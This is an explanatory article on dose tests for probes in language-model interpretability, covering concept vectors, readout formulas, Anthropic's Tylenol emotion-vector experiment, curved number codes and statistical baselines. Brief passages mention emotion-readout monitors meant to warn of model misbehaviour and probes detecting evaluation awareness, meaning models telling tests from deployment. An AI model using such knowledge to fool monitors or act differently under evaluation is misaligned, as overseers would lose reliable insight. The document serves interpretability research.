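# Dose tests of probes: what a rising readout shows about whether a language model encodes a graded concept

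## How a dose test of a probe works

A probe takes some of the numbers a language model computes while processing a text and turns them into a single reading of how strongly a concept, such as fear or deception, figures in that text. To check a probe with a dose test, researchers write a series of prompts that differ only in the degree of one thing, such as how many milligrams of a drug someone has taken. They then look at whether the reading rises or falls steadily as the degree increases. A steady rise is some evidence that the model represents the graded thing internally and that the probe has found that representation.

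In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published a test of this kind in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*. They gave the model Claude Sonnet 4.5 messages from a user who had taken some amount of Tylenol, a painkiller that damages the liver in overdose. The reading for "afraid" rose with the amount. Anthropic's public summary of the same title (2026) suggests monitoring such readings during training and deployment, since a spike in "desperate" or "panic" could warn that the model is about to misbehave. Such a monitor is useful only if a higher reading means there is more of what it is meant to measure.

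### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which can be words, pieces of words, digits or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes these lists through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer uses a token's list and the lists of earlier tokens to compute an update, which it adds to the token's list. This running list is called the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is an activation.

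Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google, has 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each activation. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) used it to repeat a large part of the Anthropic study. Anthropic has not disclosed these figures for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

In such a model, the activation at each token can depend only on that token and the ones before it. In "I just took 8000 mg", the activation at "took" cannot depend on the number that follows. The activation at the last token of the prompt can depend on the whole prompt.

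### Concept vectors

An activation of 4,608 numbers is a point in a space of 4,608 dimensions, and a concept vector is a direction in that space built to stand for a concept. The usual recipe is a difference of means. Researchers collect texts that express the concept and texts for contrast, run both sets through the model, average the activations within each set, and subtract:

$$\mathbf{v} = \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{concept}} - \boldsymbol{\mu}_{\text{contrast}}$$

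Whatever the two sets share, such as ordinary English grammar, ideally cancels, and what remains is the way they differ.

The direction of a concept's vector depends on what the concept is contrasted with. In *From Stories to Features*, Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 1,036 concepts, each contrasted with a named opposite, such as warmth with coldness. They treat the pair as defining the direction, since the same concept paired with a different opposite can give a different vector. Sofroniew and colleagues instead subtracted the average over all their emotions, so their "afraid" vector points from the average emotional story towards the average fearful one. It represents fear relative to other emotions, which is not quite the same as fear relative to no emotion.

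The number of texts used to build a probe also matters, and it affects the probe's direction more than its ability to tell texts apart. With only eight stories on each side, Scherbakov and colleagues got vectors that sorted unseen stories well. For the median concept, a random story expressing the concept outscored a random story expressing its opposite 81 to 93 percent of the time, depending on the model. Yet much of each vector's direction depended on which stories were sampled: two such vectors built independently had a cosine similarity (a measure of agreement in direction, defined below) of only 0.39 to 0.47, where 1 means identical directions. The similarity rose to 0.91 to 0.93 with 128 stories, and was at least 0.994 between vectors built from two halves of the full thousand.

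### From an activation to a readout

The readout is the number a probe gives for one prompt. Two formulas are in common use. The projection of an activation **h** onto the concept vector **v** measures how far **h** extends in that direction:

$$p(\mathbf{h}) = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

The dot in the numerator means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and summing, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. Cosine similarity divides by the length of the activation as well:

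$$\cos(\mathbf{h},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{h}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{h}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

It runs from −1 (opposite directions) through 0 (a right angle) to 1 (the same direction) and ignores how long the activation is.

Two dimensions are enough to see the arithmetic. Suppose the fearful stories have a mean activation of (6, 5) and the stories for all emotions together have a mean of (3, 1). The concept vector is the difference, (3, 4), and its length is 5. Now take three prompts with made-up activations:

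| Prompt | Activation | Projection | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (4, 1) | 3.2 | 0.78 |
| B | (4, 3) | 4.8 | 0.96 |
| C | (8, 2) | 6.4 | 0.78 |

For prompt A, the projection is (4 × 3 + 1 × 4) / 5 = 3.2, and dividing it by the activation's length, about 4.12, gives a cosine of 0.78. From A to B, both readouts rise because the activation turns towards the concept vector. From A to C, the activation doubles in length without turning, so the projection doubles and the cosine stays the same. A series of prompts can therefore show a trend by one measure and none by the other. The two measures are also easy to mix up. In *Reproduction Report (Part 1)*, Hong (2026) repeats the Tylenol test on the open model Llama 3.1 8B and labels values running from −1.5 to 2.0 as cosine similarities, but a cosine must lie between −1 and 1.

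In a dose test the change in the readout carries the information, and its level carries much less. For two prompts from the same series, the difference in projection is

$$p(\mathbf{h}_2) - p(\mathbf{h}_1) = \frac{(\mathbf{h}_2-\mathbf{h}_1)\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

so anything the two activations have in common drops out. A readout of zero does not mean "no fear", and a negative one does not mean courage.

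A prompt of thirty tokens has thirty activations at every layer, so the researcher must also choose a readout position, which is the token whose activation is read or the set of tokens whose activations are averaged. A reading taken at the number itself would also reflect whatever the model stores about that particular token. Reading at a later token that is identical in every prompt avoids this, but the reading then depends on what the model has carried forward to that point.

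### The emotion vectors of Claude Sonnet 4.5

Sofroniew and colleagues started from a list of 171 emotion words, including "happy", "calm", "desperate" and "afraid". They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories of about a paragraph in which a character feels a given emotion. It wrote 12 stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, or 205,200 stories in all. The stories had to convey the emotion without naming it, so the "afraid" vector cannot simply be a detector for the word "afraid". The team checked the content by reading ten stories for each of thirty emotions. Hollowell generated a new set with the same prompt, read 300 of the stories, and judged that 298 clearly showed the intended emotion and none used the banned word.

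The researchers then ran the stories back through the model and recorded the residual stream at each layer. For each story they averaged the activations from the 50th token onward, on the reasoning that by then the emotion should be apparent. They averaged these story activations within each emotion and subtracted the mean across emotions:

$$\mathbf{v}_e = \boldsymbol{\mu}_e - \frac{1}{171}\sum_{e'}\boldsymbol{\mu}_{e'}$$

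One more step followed, because the readouts sometimes moved for reasons that had nothing to do with emotion. The team ran emotionally neutral transcripts through the model and computed the principal components of the activations, meaning the directions along which the activations vary most. They kept as many components as it took to account for half the variance and removed them from every emotion vector. With **u**₁, **u**₂ and so on for those components, each of length 1, the cleaned vector is

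$$\mathbf{v}'_e = \mathbf{v}_e - \sum_i (\mathbf{v}_e\cdot\mathbf{u}_i)\,\mathbf{u}_i$$

If neutral text in the two-dimensional example varied mostly along the first coordinate, this step would turn (3, 4) into (0, 4). Sofroniew and colleagues report that the step smoothed out some token-to-token fluctuation, and that their qualitative findings hold without the step.

Anthropic published the prompt for the neutral dialogues but not the dialogues themselves, so anyone repeating the work has to guess at part of this step. Hollowell generated 500 dialogues from that prompt, and cleaning with them removed 18 percent of the variance in the raw vectors on Gemma. Hong instead used 200 factual question-and-answer exchanges, which are neutral in a different sense and may not remove the same things.

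Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model for most of their analyses, including checks on ordinary text. On a large collection of documents, each vector read highest on passages that illustrate its emotion. They also wrote twelve short user messages that imply an emotion without naming it, and the matching vectors responded. The message for "desperate", for example, was about an eviction notice after 18 months out of work.

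### The Tylenol test

A probe could tell those twelve messages apart by vocabulary alone, since a message about an eviction and one about a daughter's first steps share almost no words. This is a reasonable worry, because Hollowell found that in Gemma much of the structure among the emotion vectors is already present in the token embeddings, the fixed lists of numbers that the model assigns to tokens before any layer combines them.

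The Anthropic team wrote prompt templates in which changing a number changes how strongly a person might be expected to react, while the structure and tokens stay nearly constant. They quote the template "I just took {X} mg of tylenol for my back pain", with X going from safe to dangerous amounts, and describe the user as also asking for advice. *Anthropic discovers "functional emotions" in Claude that influence its behavior*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gives the doses as 500 to 16,000 mg and the question as whether to take more. A set of prompts made from one template and differing only in dose is a graded series.

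The team presented each prompt as a user's message followed by "Assistant:" and took the readout at the colon, the last token before the model's reply. As the claimed dose grew to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" readout rose more and more strongly and the "calm" readout fell. The fall in "calm" is not fully independent evidence. Emotions of opposite valence (pleasant against unpleasant) tend to have vectors with negative cosine similarity in this model, so a prompt that moves the activation towards "afraid" also lowers "calm" somewhat.

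The published figure covers six templates, each with curves for "afraid", "happy", "sad" and "calm". Another of these varies the number of hours someone has gone without food or drink, and "afraid" rises with the number there too. The readouts are cosine similarities, which Hong describes as lying roughly between −0.08 and 0.08. Small cosines are normal in spaces with thousands of dimensions. A random direction in Gemma's 4,608-dimensional space would typically have a cosine of about 0.015, positive or negative, with any given activation.

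The user in the template expresses no fear. In a separate experiment with eight prompts, the average readout over the first 20 tokens of the model's reply correlated much more strongly with the readout at the colon (0.87) than with the readout at the end of the user's message (0.59). Eight prompts are not many, but the result suggests that the "afraid" readout at the colon has more to do with the tone of the coming answer than with the user's mood.

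Later in the paper, Sofroniew and colleagues return to Tylenol with two prompts that differ only in the first digit of the dose. A cheerful user reports having taken either 1000 or 8000 mg, says the pain is gone, and asks for help getting more. In early layers, the readout for "terrified" at that digit shows no clear systematic difference between the prompts. In later layers the readout is higher for 8000 mg, and the gap peaks at the colon. This test keeps the length of the number fixed, unlike a series from 500 to 16,000, and tracks the difference across layers. Because it uses only two doses, it cannot show whether the readout rises steadily.

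### What the design supports

The paper concludes from the numerical templates that the emotion vectors track the meaning of the prompt rather than surface patterns of words or numbers.

The prompts in a series have the same words in the same order and differ only in the number, so "pain" or "tylenol" cannot by itself raise the readout at one dose and not at another. Any difference between two readouts must start with the number. Since the team took the readouts at the colon, which comes after the number, some effect of the number must have carried forward to that later position.

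The danger of the dose rises along the series, but so does the size of the number. Between 500 and 16,000, the number of digits also grows from three to five, possibly with extra tokens. A readout that followed any of these features would also rise with the dose. Each is a confound, meaning something other than the concept that changes along with the dose and could move the readout. The cleaning step isn't guaranteed to remove these confounds, because it removes only what varies a great deal in neutral dialogue, and quantities may play little part there. A rising curve also doesn't show whether the probe responds to fear in particular or to a neighbouring concept such as danger or medical urgency. Nor does it show whether the model uses the direction, which the team investigated by steering, that is, by adding emotion vectors to the activations and watching the output.

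To separate the effect of danger from the effect of the number's size, one would put the same numbers into a sentence where a larger number is harmless and read the probe's output at the same colon.

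## What it means for a model to encode a graded concept

That comparison would test whether the probe is specific to danger, but specificity is only one of the things people mean when they say a model encodes a concept. Let X be anything that comes in degrees, such as how dangerous a situation is. Someone who says "the model encodes X" could be making any of at least five claims, listed here from weakest to strongest.

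| Claim | What has to hold |
|---|---|
| Difference | The activation changes when X changes. |
| Linear readability | Some linear function of the activation recovers X, at least roughly. |
| Order | The probe's readout is higher whenever X is greater. |
| Equal steps | Equal increases in X raise the readout by equal amounts. |
| Specificity | The readout follows X and stays put when only X's correlates change. |

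A model can encode X in its activations without using X to produce its answer.

### Which of the claims a dose test addresses

Changing a prompt almost always changes the model's activations, so a difference in activations alone is no evidence that the model encodes danger. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, with randomly initialised weights and ordinary training, two different prompts give different activations at the last token with probability one. The paper also reports billions of comparisons on six language models, in which no two prompts gave the same activation. So the activation at the colon differs between 4000 mg and 4001 mg, but it would also differ if the user had written "Tylenol" with a capital letter.

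Researchers test linear readability by fitting a linear function that predicts X from the activations on some prompts, then checking its predictions on others. The usual score is R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. A good score means that X can be read along some direction in activation space, whereas order, equal steps and specificity are claims about one particular probe. Sofroniew and colleagues built their "afraid" vector from stories, not doses, so the dose could be perfectly readable along another direction even if the "afraid" readout did not change with it.

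How well a probe can read a degree may also depend on what the prompt asks for. *Latent Ordinal Evidence, Misaligned Outputs* (2026) trained linear readouts to recover ordered labels from models that take images as well as text. When the prompt described the rating scale, the rank correlation between readout and label (1 means the same order) was between 0.756 and 0.938 for every combination of model and dataset, even though the models' own answers still got some grades wrong. With a neutral prompt, the correlation was only 0.255 to 0.365 on the dataset where that prompt did worst. The result of a dose test might likewise depend on whether the user asks about taking more or only states the amount.

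A linear regression can fit equally spaced values well even if the model doesn't encode them in equal steps. In *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2026) studied how a model tracks which fact belongs to which entity in a text. They fitted a regression from activations to the order in which a text introduces its entities, and a few dimensions were enough for a near-perfect fit. The regression also worked after they respaced the positions exponentially or logarithmically. With several dimensions, the regression can use a different direction to fit each spacing, so a good fit to 1, 2, 3, 4 is evidence that the model encodes order, but not that it encodes equal steps.

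A fixed probe can't be adjusted to fit the doses, so one can read the size of its steps off the curve. But whether steps count as equal depends on the unit, and milligrams don't measure danger. Going from 500 to 1000 mg of Tylenol adds little danger for the user, while going from 4000 to 8000 mg adds a great deal. Models may also represent numbers on a scale that is closer to logarithmic than linear.

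Specificity comes last in the table because it takes the most work to establish. Every correlate of X needs its own control. A probe that responds only to danger can still rise in unequal steps. Equal steps don't establish specificity either, because the probe may be following the size of the number instead of the danger.

A dose test checks whether the readout rises in order with the dose, for one probe, one template and one readout position. It cannot by itself show that the probe responds specifically to the concept, because the confounds also rise with the dose.

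### Linear and monotone representation

Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, gave the idea of an ordered representation a precise definition. Their main example is the year in which a person was born, such as 1902 for the philosopher Karl Popper. Let **x**ᵢ be the model's activation for person *i* and *q*ᵢ the year. The model represents birth years linearly if there is a single vector **u** such that, for any two people born in different years,

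$$\mathbf{x}_i-\mathbf{x}_j=\alpha_{ij}\,\mathbf{u},\qquad \alpha_{ij}>0$$

where one takes the two people in whichever order makes the multiple positive. All the activations then lie along one line, though not necessarily in the right sequence. The representation is also monotone (they write "monotonic") if, for any three people with *q*ₕ > *q*ᵢ > *q*ⱼ,

$$\alpha_{hj}>\alpha_{ij}$$

People born in 1800, 1902 and 1990 must then appear in that order along the line.

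This condition is too strict for real activations if taken literally, because two people differ in much besides their year of birth. The prompts in a graded series come closer to meeting it because they differ only in the number. Even so, a dose test checks a weaker condition, that for every pair of doses, the activation has a larger component along the concept vector at the higher dose than at the lower one. Changes in the activations at right angles to the vector don't affect the result.

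Heinzerling and Inui took 1,000 well-known entities for each of six properties: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. They asked Llama 2 13B questions such as "In what year was Nina Foch born?" and recorded the activation at the last token of the name. They then predicted the model's own answer, right or wrong, using partial least squares, a regression method that looks for the few directions in the activations most closely related to a target. Seven directions predicted birth year with an R² of 0.91. R² was 0.43 for elevation and at least 0.79 for the other properties. Regressions on shuffled answers had no predictive power.

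The model's representation of years took up more than one dimension, even though years vary along only one. Across the models and properties tested, it generally took two or three directions to reach 80 percent of the best R² and two to six to reach 95 percent. A single probe may therefore capture only part of the information an activation contains about a quantity.

The researchers also reversed the logic of a dose test by varying how strongly they steered along these directions and looking for an ordered change in the model's answer. Steering along one birth-year direction changed the model's answer for Popper's birth year from 1902 to 1929, 1957, 1968 and then 2012. On 100 new entities per property, the average rank correlation between steering strength and answer was 0.84 for birth year and 0.65 for population. The answers moved in jumps. For the German town of Zittau, the model's answer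 went from 40,000 to 10 million at the first step and later stuck at 7.5 billion, roughly the population of the Earth. That sequence had a rank correlation of 0.98, so answers can be almost perfectly ordered even when the steps between them are very uneven.

In the same experiments, steering along a direction fitted to one property also changed the answers to questions about others. In Llama 2 13B, the average rank correlation was 0.85 for the intended property and 0.58 for the rest. In the smaller Llama 2 7B, it was 0.65 and 0.53, so the effect was hardly specific. Some of this is to be expected, since people born later usually die later. But Heinzerling and Inui suggest that some of these directions may encode a generic range from small to large, which the model converts into years or metres depending on the question. If a probe for fear overlapped with such a direction, its readout would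 rise with almost any number.

### Slopes, steps and saturation

A model could also respond to the Tylenol prompts by only sorting them into "overdose" and "not an overdose", without representing degrees of danger. The readout would then jump at the threshold and stay flat on either side, whereas with a graded concept it would change throughout the range. The readout could also saturate, rising at first and then leveling off, perhaps because twice a lethal dose is not much worse than a lethal one.

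These invented curves show all three for a dose *d* in milligrams. The sloped line is *d*/16,000, the step goes from 0 to 1 at 6,000 mg, and the saturating curve is *d*/(*d* + 4,000).

| Dose (mg) | Slope | Step | Saturation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.06 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2,000 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 4,000 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 8,000 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 16,000 | 1.00 | 1 | 0.80 |

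None of the three columns reverses, so all count as monotone trends. Even the step has a rank correlation of 0.83 with the dose. Distinguishing a step from a slope requires several doses on the same side of the supposed threshold, such as 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 mg. It also requires looking at each series separately, because if ten templates each jump at a different dose, their average will climb smoothly.

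Real curves can combine a slope and a step. Cacioli (2026), in *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States*, measured the distances between activations for the numbers 4 to 20 in six models. The best fit was logarithmic spacing plus a fixed extra distance between numbers on opposite sides of 10. A similar jump appeared at 100. No jump appeared at 15, or between cold and hot temperatures at around 22 °C, where the category changes but the format of the number does not. A jump in a dose curve may therefore come from an added digit rather than a threshold in the concept.

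The layer can also affect whether a response looks like a slope or a step. In several models, the activations for the seven days of the week lie on a ring in calendar order. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) steered Llama 3.1 8B around this ring in equal steps. Steering in layer 2 barely changed the output near each day but changed it rapidly between days. In layer 28, close to the output, the response was much smoother. They conclude that the model has seven separate states rather than a continuous scale, though they note that low sensitivity to steering is not yet a fully reliable sign of such a state.

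They also tried prompts with graded uncertainty, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves." The activations stayed near one day or the other instead of filling the gap. They were closer to the centre of the ring when the prompt was less certain, and their distance from it was 21 to 27 percent smaller for an even split than for full confidence. The same activations thus held a category (the day) in their angle and a degree (of certainty) in their distance from the centre. Along a series of prompts running from "always Monday" to "always Tuesday", that distance falls and then rises.

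### When the code is curved

It is tempting to assume that if a model encodes a quantity, a probe for it must give a monotone readout. A helix, the shape of a coiled spring, is a counterexample. Suppose a quantity X runs from 0 to 8 and the activation has three coordinates:

$$\mathbf{h}(X)=\left(\cos\frac{2\pi X}{8},\ \sin\frac{2\pi X}{8},\ \frac{X}{4}\right)$$

The first two coordinates go once around a circle while the third climbs steadily. Every value of X has its own activation, and multiplying the third coordinate by 4 recovers X exactly. Here are the projections onto three probes of length 1:

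| X | Activation | Probe (0, 1, 0) | Probe (0, 0.8, 0.6) | Probe (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | (0.71, 0.71, 0.25) | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.25 |
| 2 | (0, 1, 0.5) | 1 | 1.10 | 0.50 |
| 3 | (−0.71, 0.71, 0.75) | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.75 |
| 4 | (−1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 5 | (−0.71, −0.71, 1.25) | −0.71 | 0.18 | 1.25 |
| 6 | (0, −1, 1.5) | −1 | 0.10 | 1.50 |
| 7 | (0.71, −0.71, 1.75) | −0.71 | 0.48 | 1.75 |
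| 8 | (1, 0, 2) | 0 | 1.20 | 2.00 |

The probe along the helix's axis gives a straight line. The probe at right angles to the axis gives a wave, with the same readout at 0, 4 and 8. The tilted probe's readout rises, falls and rises again, but a researcher who tested it only at 0, 4 and 8 would get 0, 0.60 and 1.20, which lie on a straight line.

A readout rises wherever the activation is moving in a direction less than 90 degrees from the probe. For this helix, the readout rises along the whole length only if the probe points within about 18 degrees of the axis. Without the third coordinate, the helix becomes a circle, and the readout of any probe in its plane rises and falls over a full turn, even though the angle around the circle still identifies any value from 0 to 7.

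Codes like this exist in real models. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found the days of the week and the months of the year arranged in circles in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. For day number α, the ideal position is

$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7},\ \sin\frac{2\pi\alpha}{7}\right)$$

Replacing one day's position on the circle with another's in early layers changed the answers to questions such as "Two days from Monday is" almost as much as replacing the whole activation. Because days and months repeat, we should not expect a monotone readout over a full cycle. But the years of the twentieth century also appeared in a circular arrangement in GPT-2, even though years do not repeat.

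Numbers have a helical code. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number *a* between 0 and 99 as

$$\mathbf{h}(a)=C\left[a,\ \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T_1},\ \ldots\right]^{\top},\qquad T=2,\,5,\,10,\,100$$

where *C* is a matrix that places these nine values in activation space. The first value is the axis of the helix, and the others are circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 numbers. On the circle with period 10, for instance, 8 and 18 share a position. The model fitted GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B. In GPT-J, the direction along which activations vary most is close to a straight line from 0 to 99, but it breaks sharply at 100 when the range is extended to 360. A probe near the axis would pass a dose test on two-digit numbers, while one with much weight on the circles would waver.

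*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) shows most clearly that a linear function can predict a quantity accurately even when the model doesn't represent it along a straight line. The paper studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires keeping count of the characters in the current line. A linear function of the activation after layer 1 predicts the count with an R² of 0.985. But the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95 percent of its variance.

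The activation for one count is similar to those for neighbouring counts, points partly in the opposite direction from those for counts somewhat further away, and is partly similar again to those for counts further still. The team also trained a separate probe for each count, and each probe's response falls as the count moves away from its peak, then rises again. So a vector built from examples of one degree of a quantity can fail a dose test even when a linear function fitted across the whole range succeeds.

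Gurnee and colleagues explain the curvature by noting that if 150 counts sat on a straight line, either the ends would be very far apart or neighbouring counts would be too close to tell apart. The number of characters left in a line of text has a smaller range, and two dimensions capture 92 percent of its variance. Fear may need only a few distinguishable degrees, so a curved code would be less necessary, but none of these studies tested an emotion. Real curves are also unlikely to match an ideal shape closely. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fitted an idealised helix to character counts from 20 to 300 and got an R² of only 0.18 in the base model.

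A model can also encode a concept in a different direction from the one researchers examine. Engels and colleagues found that "very early on Monday" shifts the activation towards Sunday and "very late" shifts it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the circle of days also encodes time of day. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts with clock times, but they were at most 6.3 degrees, compared with 44 to 60 degrees between neighbouring days. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", produced shifts of similar size. Steering halfway to the next day changed the model's prediction of the hour by less than 0.02 hours, whereas an equally strong push along a direction outside the plane of the circle changed it by one to two hours. A probe inside that plane would have shown a small, orderly trend with time of day but missed the direction that affects the prediction.

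### What a failed dose test rules out

If the readout stays flat or reverses, the probe does not order those prompts by degree at that layer and position. This is decisive for a monitor of the kind Anthropic suggests, because it relies on a fixed probe and would miss the information even if it were available in another direction.

A failed dose test is much weaker evidence about the model. The model's encoding of the concept may curve, lie along a different direction from the probe's, or have a threshold outside the range of doses tested. The model may not have computed the danger by that layer, or the template may not lead it to do so. Since different prompts almost always produce different activations, a failed dose test can never show that the information is absent.

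A researcher can narrow this down by fitting a new linear function to the same activations. With six doses and thousands of numbers in each activation, the function can nearly always match the six doses exactly, so the researcher has to test it on doses and templates left out of the fit. If it predicts those, the original probe missed something linearly readable, though that might be only the number, which the model needs just to repeat the dose back to the user. If it doesn't, a plot of the average activation at each dose may still show a curve or a set of clusters.

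## Measuring a monotone trend, and how often one appears by chance

To call a dose test passed or failed, a researcher needs a rule for how orderly the readouts have to be. The strictest rule is strict monotonicity. With *k* doses in increasing order and readouts *p*₁ to *p*ₖ, it requires

$$p_1<p_2<\dots<p_k$$

A single reversal, however small, breaks this rule, and a series with more doses gives more chances for one. Most researchers therefore use a rank correlation, which measures how closely the readout follows the order of the doses.

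### Scoring a trend

Spearman's rank correlation replaces the doses and the readouts by their ranks and computes an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. If no readouts tie and *d*ᵢ is the difference between the rank of dose *i* and the rank of its readout, this comes to

$$\rho = 1-\frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{k(k^2-1)}$$

Kendall's rank correlation works on pairs of doses. If *C* is the number of pairs in which the higher dose has the higher readout and *D* the number in which it has the lower one, then

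$$\tau=\frac{C-D}{k(k-1)/2}$$

Both run from −1 for a perfectly falling series to 1 for a perfectly rising one. These invented readouts for five doses show how the measures differ:

| Readouts, lowest dose first | Strictly rising | Spearman | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 9 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 1, 2, 3, 5, 4 | no | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| 2, 1, 4, 3, 5 | no | 0.8 | 0.6 |
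| 2, 3, 4, 5, 1 | no | 0 | 0.2 |

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) recommends Spearman's correlation because it is more robust to outliers than Pearson's and can capture nonlinear trends. However, it gives the first two rows the same score, although nearly all of the rise in the second happens at the last step. Rank correlations also don't reflect where a reversal occurs. The third series scores 0.9 with a drop at the highest dose, where a fear monitor matters most, but it would score the same if the drop came between the two lowest doses instead. In the fourth series, the readout falls at two of the four steps, and the correlation is still 0.8.

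With several templates, a researcher can test for a common order. Page's test ranks the readouts within each template, adds up the ranks at each dose to get totals *R*₁ to *R*ₖ, and weights each total by the position of its dose:

$$L=\sum_{j=1}^{k} j\,R_j$$

For six templates and five doses, *L* is 330 if every template is in the predicted order and averages 270 if the orders are random. *L* is the average of the templates' Spearman correlations, rescaled, so it also does not depend on step size. It can hide disagreement between templates, because five in perfect order and one in perfectly reversed order still have an average correlation of 0.67.

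The Jonckheere–Terpstra test is for a different design, in which each dose has separately written prompts. It compares every prompt at a lower dose with every prompt at a higher one and counts how often the higher dose has the higher readout. On a graded series, it would ignore that the 500 mg and 8000 mg prompts share a template, so differences between templates could hide the trend. A significant result from either test means that the readouts tend to rise with the dose, though they may not rise at every step.

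### What random ordering predicts

The usual chance probabilities for all these tests assume that, without a real effect, every order of the readouts is equally likely. There are *k*! orders of *k* different readouts, so a series follows one predicted order with probability 1/*k*!, which is 1/24 for four doses and 1/120 for five.

A looser criterion, such as a Spearman correlation above 0.7, is easier to meet by chance. With five doses, Spearman's formula reduces to 1 − Σ*d*²/20, so the squared rank differences must sum to less than 6. The perfect order has a sum of 0. Four orders that swap one pair of neighbours have a sum of 2, and three that swap two separate pairs have a sum of 4. The next possible sum is 6, which gives exactly 0.7. Eight of the 120 orders therefore pass, or about 7 percent. If a strong trend in either direction counts, 16 orders pass, or about 13 percent.

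By this standard, a perfect five-dose series looks like good evidence, and two of them look overwhelming.

### Why random ordering is the wrong comparison

Random ordering would be a sensible assumption if the activations at different doses were unrelated, so that the activation at 2000 mg was no more likely to lie between those at 1000 and 4000 mg than anywhere else. But the prompts in a graded series are nearly identical, and the model's activations often move gradually as a number grows. Suppose they move along a straight line:

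$$\mathbf{h}(x)=\mathbf{h}_0+f(x)\,\mathbf{u}$$

Here *x* is the dose, **u** is the direction of movement, and *f* is any function that rises with *x*. It could be the danger, the logarithm of the number or something nobody has thought of. The projection onto a probe **v** is

$$p(x)=\frac{\mathbf{h}_0\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}+f(x)\,\frac{\mathbf{u}\cdot\mathbf{v}}{\lVert\mathbf{v}\rVert}$$

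The first term is the same at every dose. The readout therefore rises at every step if **u** · **v** is positive and falls at every step if it is negative. Only a probe at exactly a right angle to **u** stays flat. A random direction gives a perfect trend every time, and it has the predicted sign half the time. The chance of a perfect five-dose series is then 1/2, where random ordering gave 1/120, and adding doses doesn't lower it. (With cosine similarity the readout can turn at most once along such a line, because the length of the activation changes too.)

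The same change of assumption weakens the evidence from Page's test. Under random ordering, a result at least as good as five perfect templates and one reversed template has a probability below 1 in 1,000. If each template instead moves the activation along its own line, unrelated to the probe, its readout is equally likely to be perfectly ordered or reversed. The probability that at least five of the six templates are correctly ordered is then 7/64, or 11 percent.

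Real activations don't stay exactly on a line. Add a departure **ε**ᵢ at each dose:

$$\mathbf{h}(x_i)=\mathbf{h}_0+f(x_i)\,\mathbf{u}+\boldsymbol{\varepsilon}_i$$

This noise stands for whatever pushes individual doses off the line, such as quirks of particular numbers. It is not randomness in the model, which computes the same activation each time it reads the same prompt.

Reading along a random direction shrinks the trend and the noise by about the same factor, so a high dimension does not make the noise swamp the trend. In a space of thousands of dimensions, such a direction is almost at a right angle to both **u** and the noise. In *d* dimensions, it typically picks up about 1/√*d* of a vector's length, or 0.015 for Gemma 2 27B. If each dose moves the activation by a length of 10 and the noise has a length of 2, the readout moves by roughly 0.15 per step with noise of about 0.03. The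 ratio of movement to noise is 5 both in the full space and in the readout.

For three equally spaced doses, the probability can be worked out exactly in the limit of many dimensions. Let *r* be the length of one step divided by the typical length of the noise, and let the noise be equally strong in all directions. The probability that a random direction gives the predicted order is

$$P=\frac14+\frac{1}{2\pi}\arcsin\frac{r^2-1}{r^2+2}$$

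| Step length / noise length | Chance of the predicted order |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 0.33 |
| 5 | 0.42 |
| 10 | 0.46 |
| no noise | 0.50 |

The first row is 1/3!, the probability that three randomly ordered readouts will be in increasing order, and the last is 1/2, the same as a coin flip. With five doses, the probability rises from 1/120 to 1/2 in the same way. A curved path complicates this because the projection may rise and fall even without noise.

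This also explains why random directions score near chance in some published controls. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) tested probes that separate evaluation prompts from ordinary deployment prompts. As a control, it projected activations from 100 prompts of each kind onto random directions, with ten random seeds for every layer of six models. The AUROC, which is the probability that a random prompt of one kind gets a higher readout than a random prompt of the other, stayed close to the chance level of 0.5. But those prompts differ from one another in topic, length and wording, so the noise is large compared with the difference between the two groups. A graded series removes nearly all of that variation, which makes a dose test cleaner but also makes a random direction more likely to pass it.

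### A better comparison

Since the ratio of step to noise is rarely known, the practical course is to measure how random directions behave on the same activations. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) sets out a general recipe. Compute a score for the real probe and for *B* null versions of it, and count how many null scores are at least as high:

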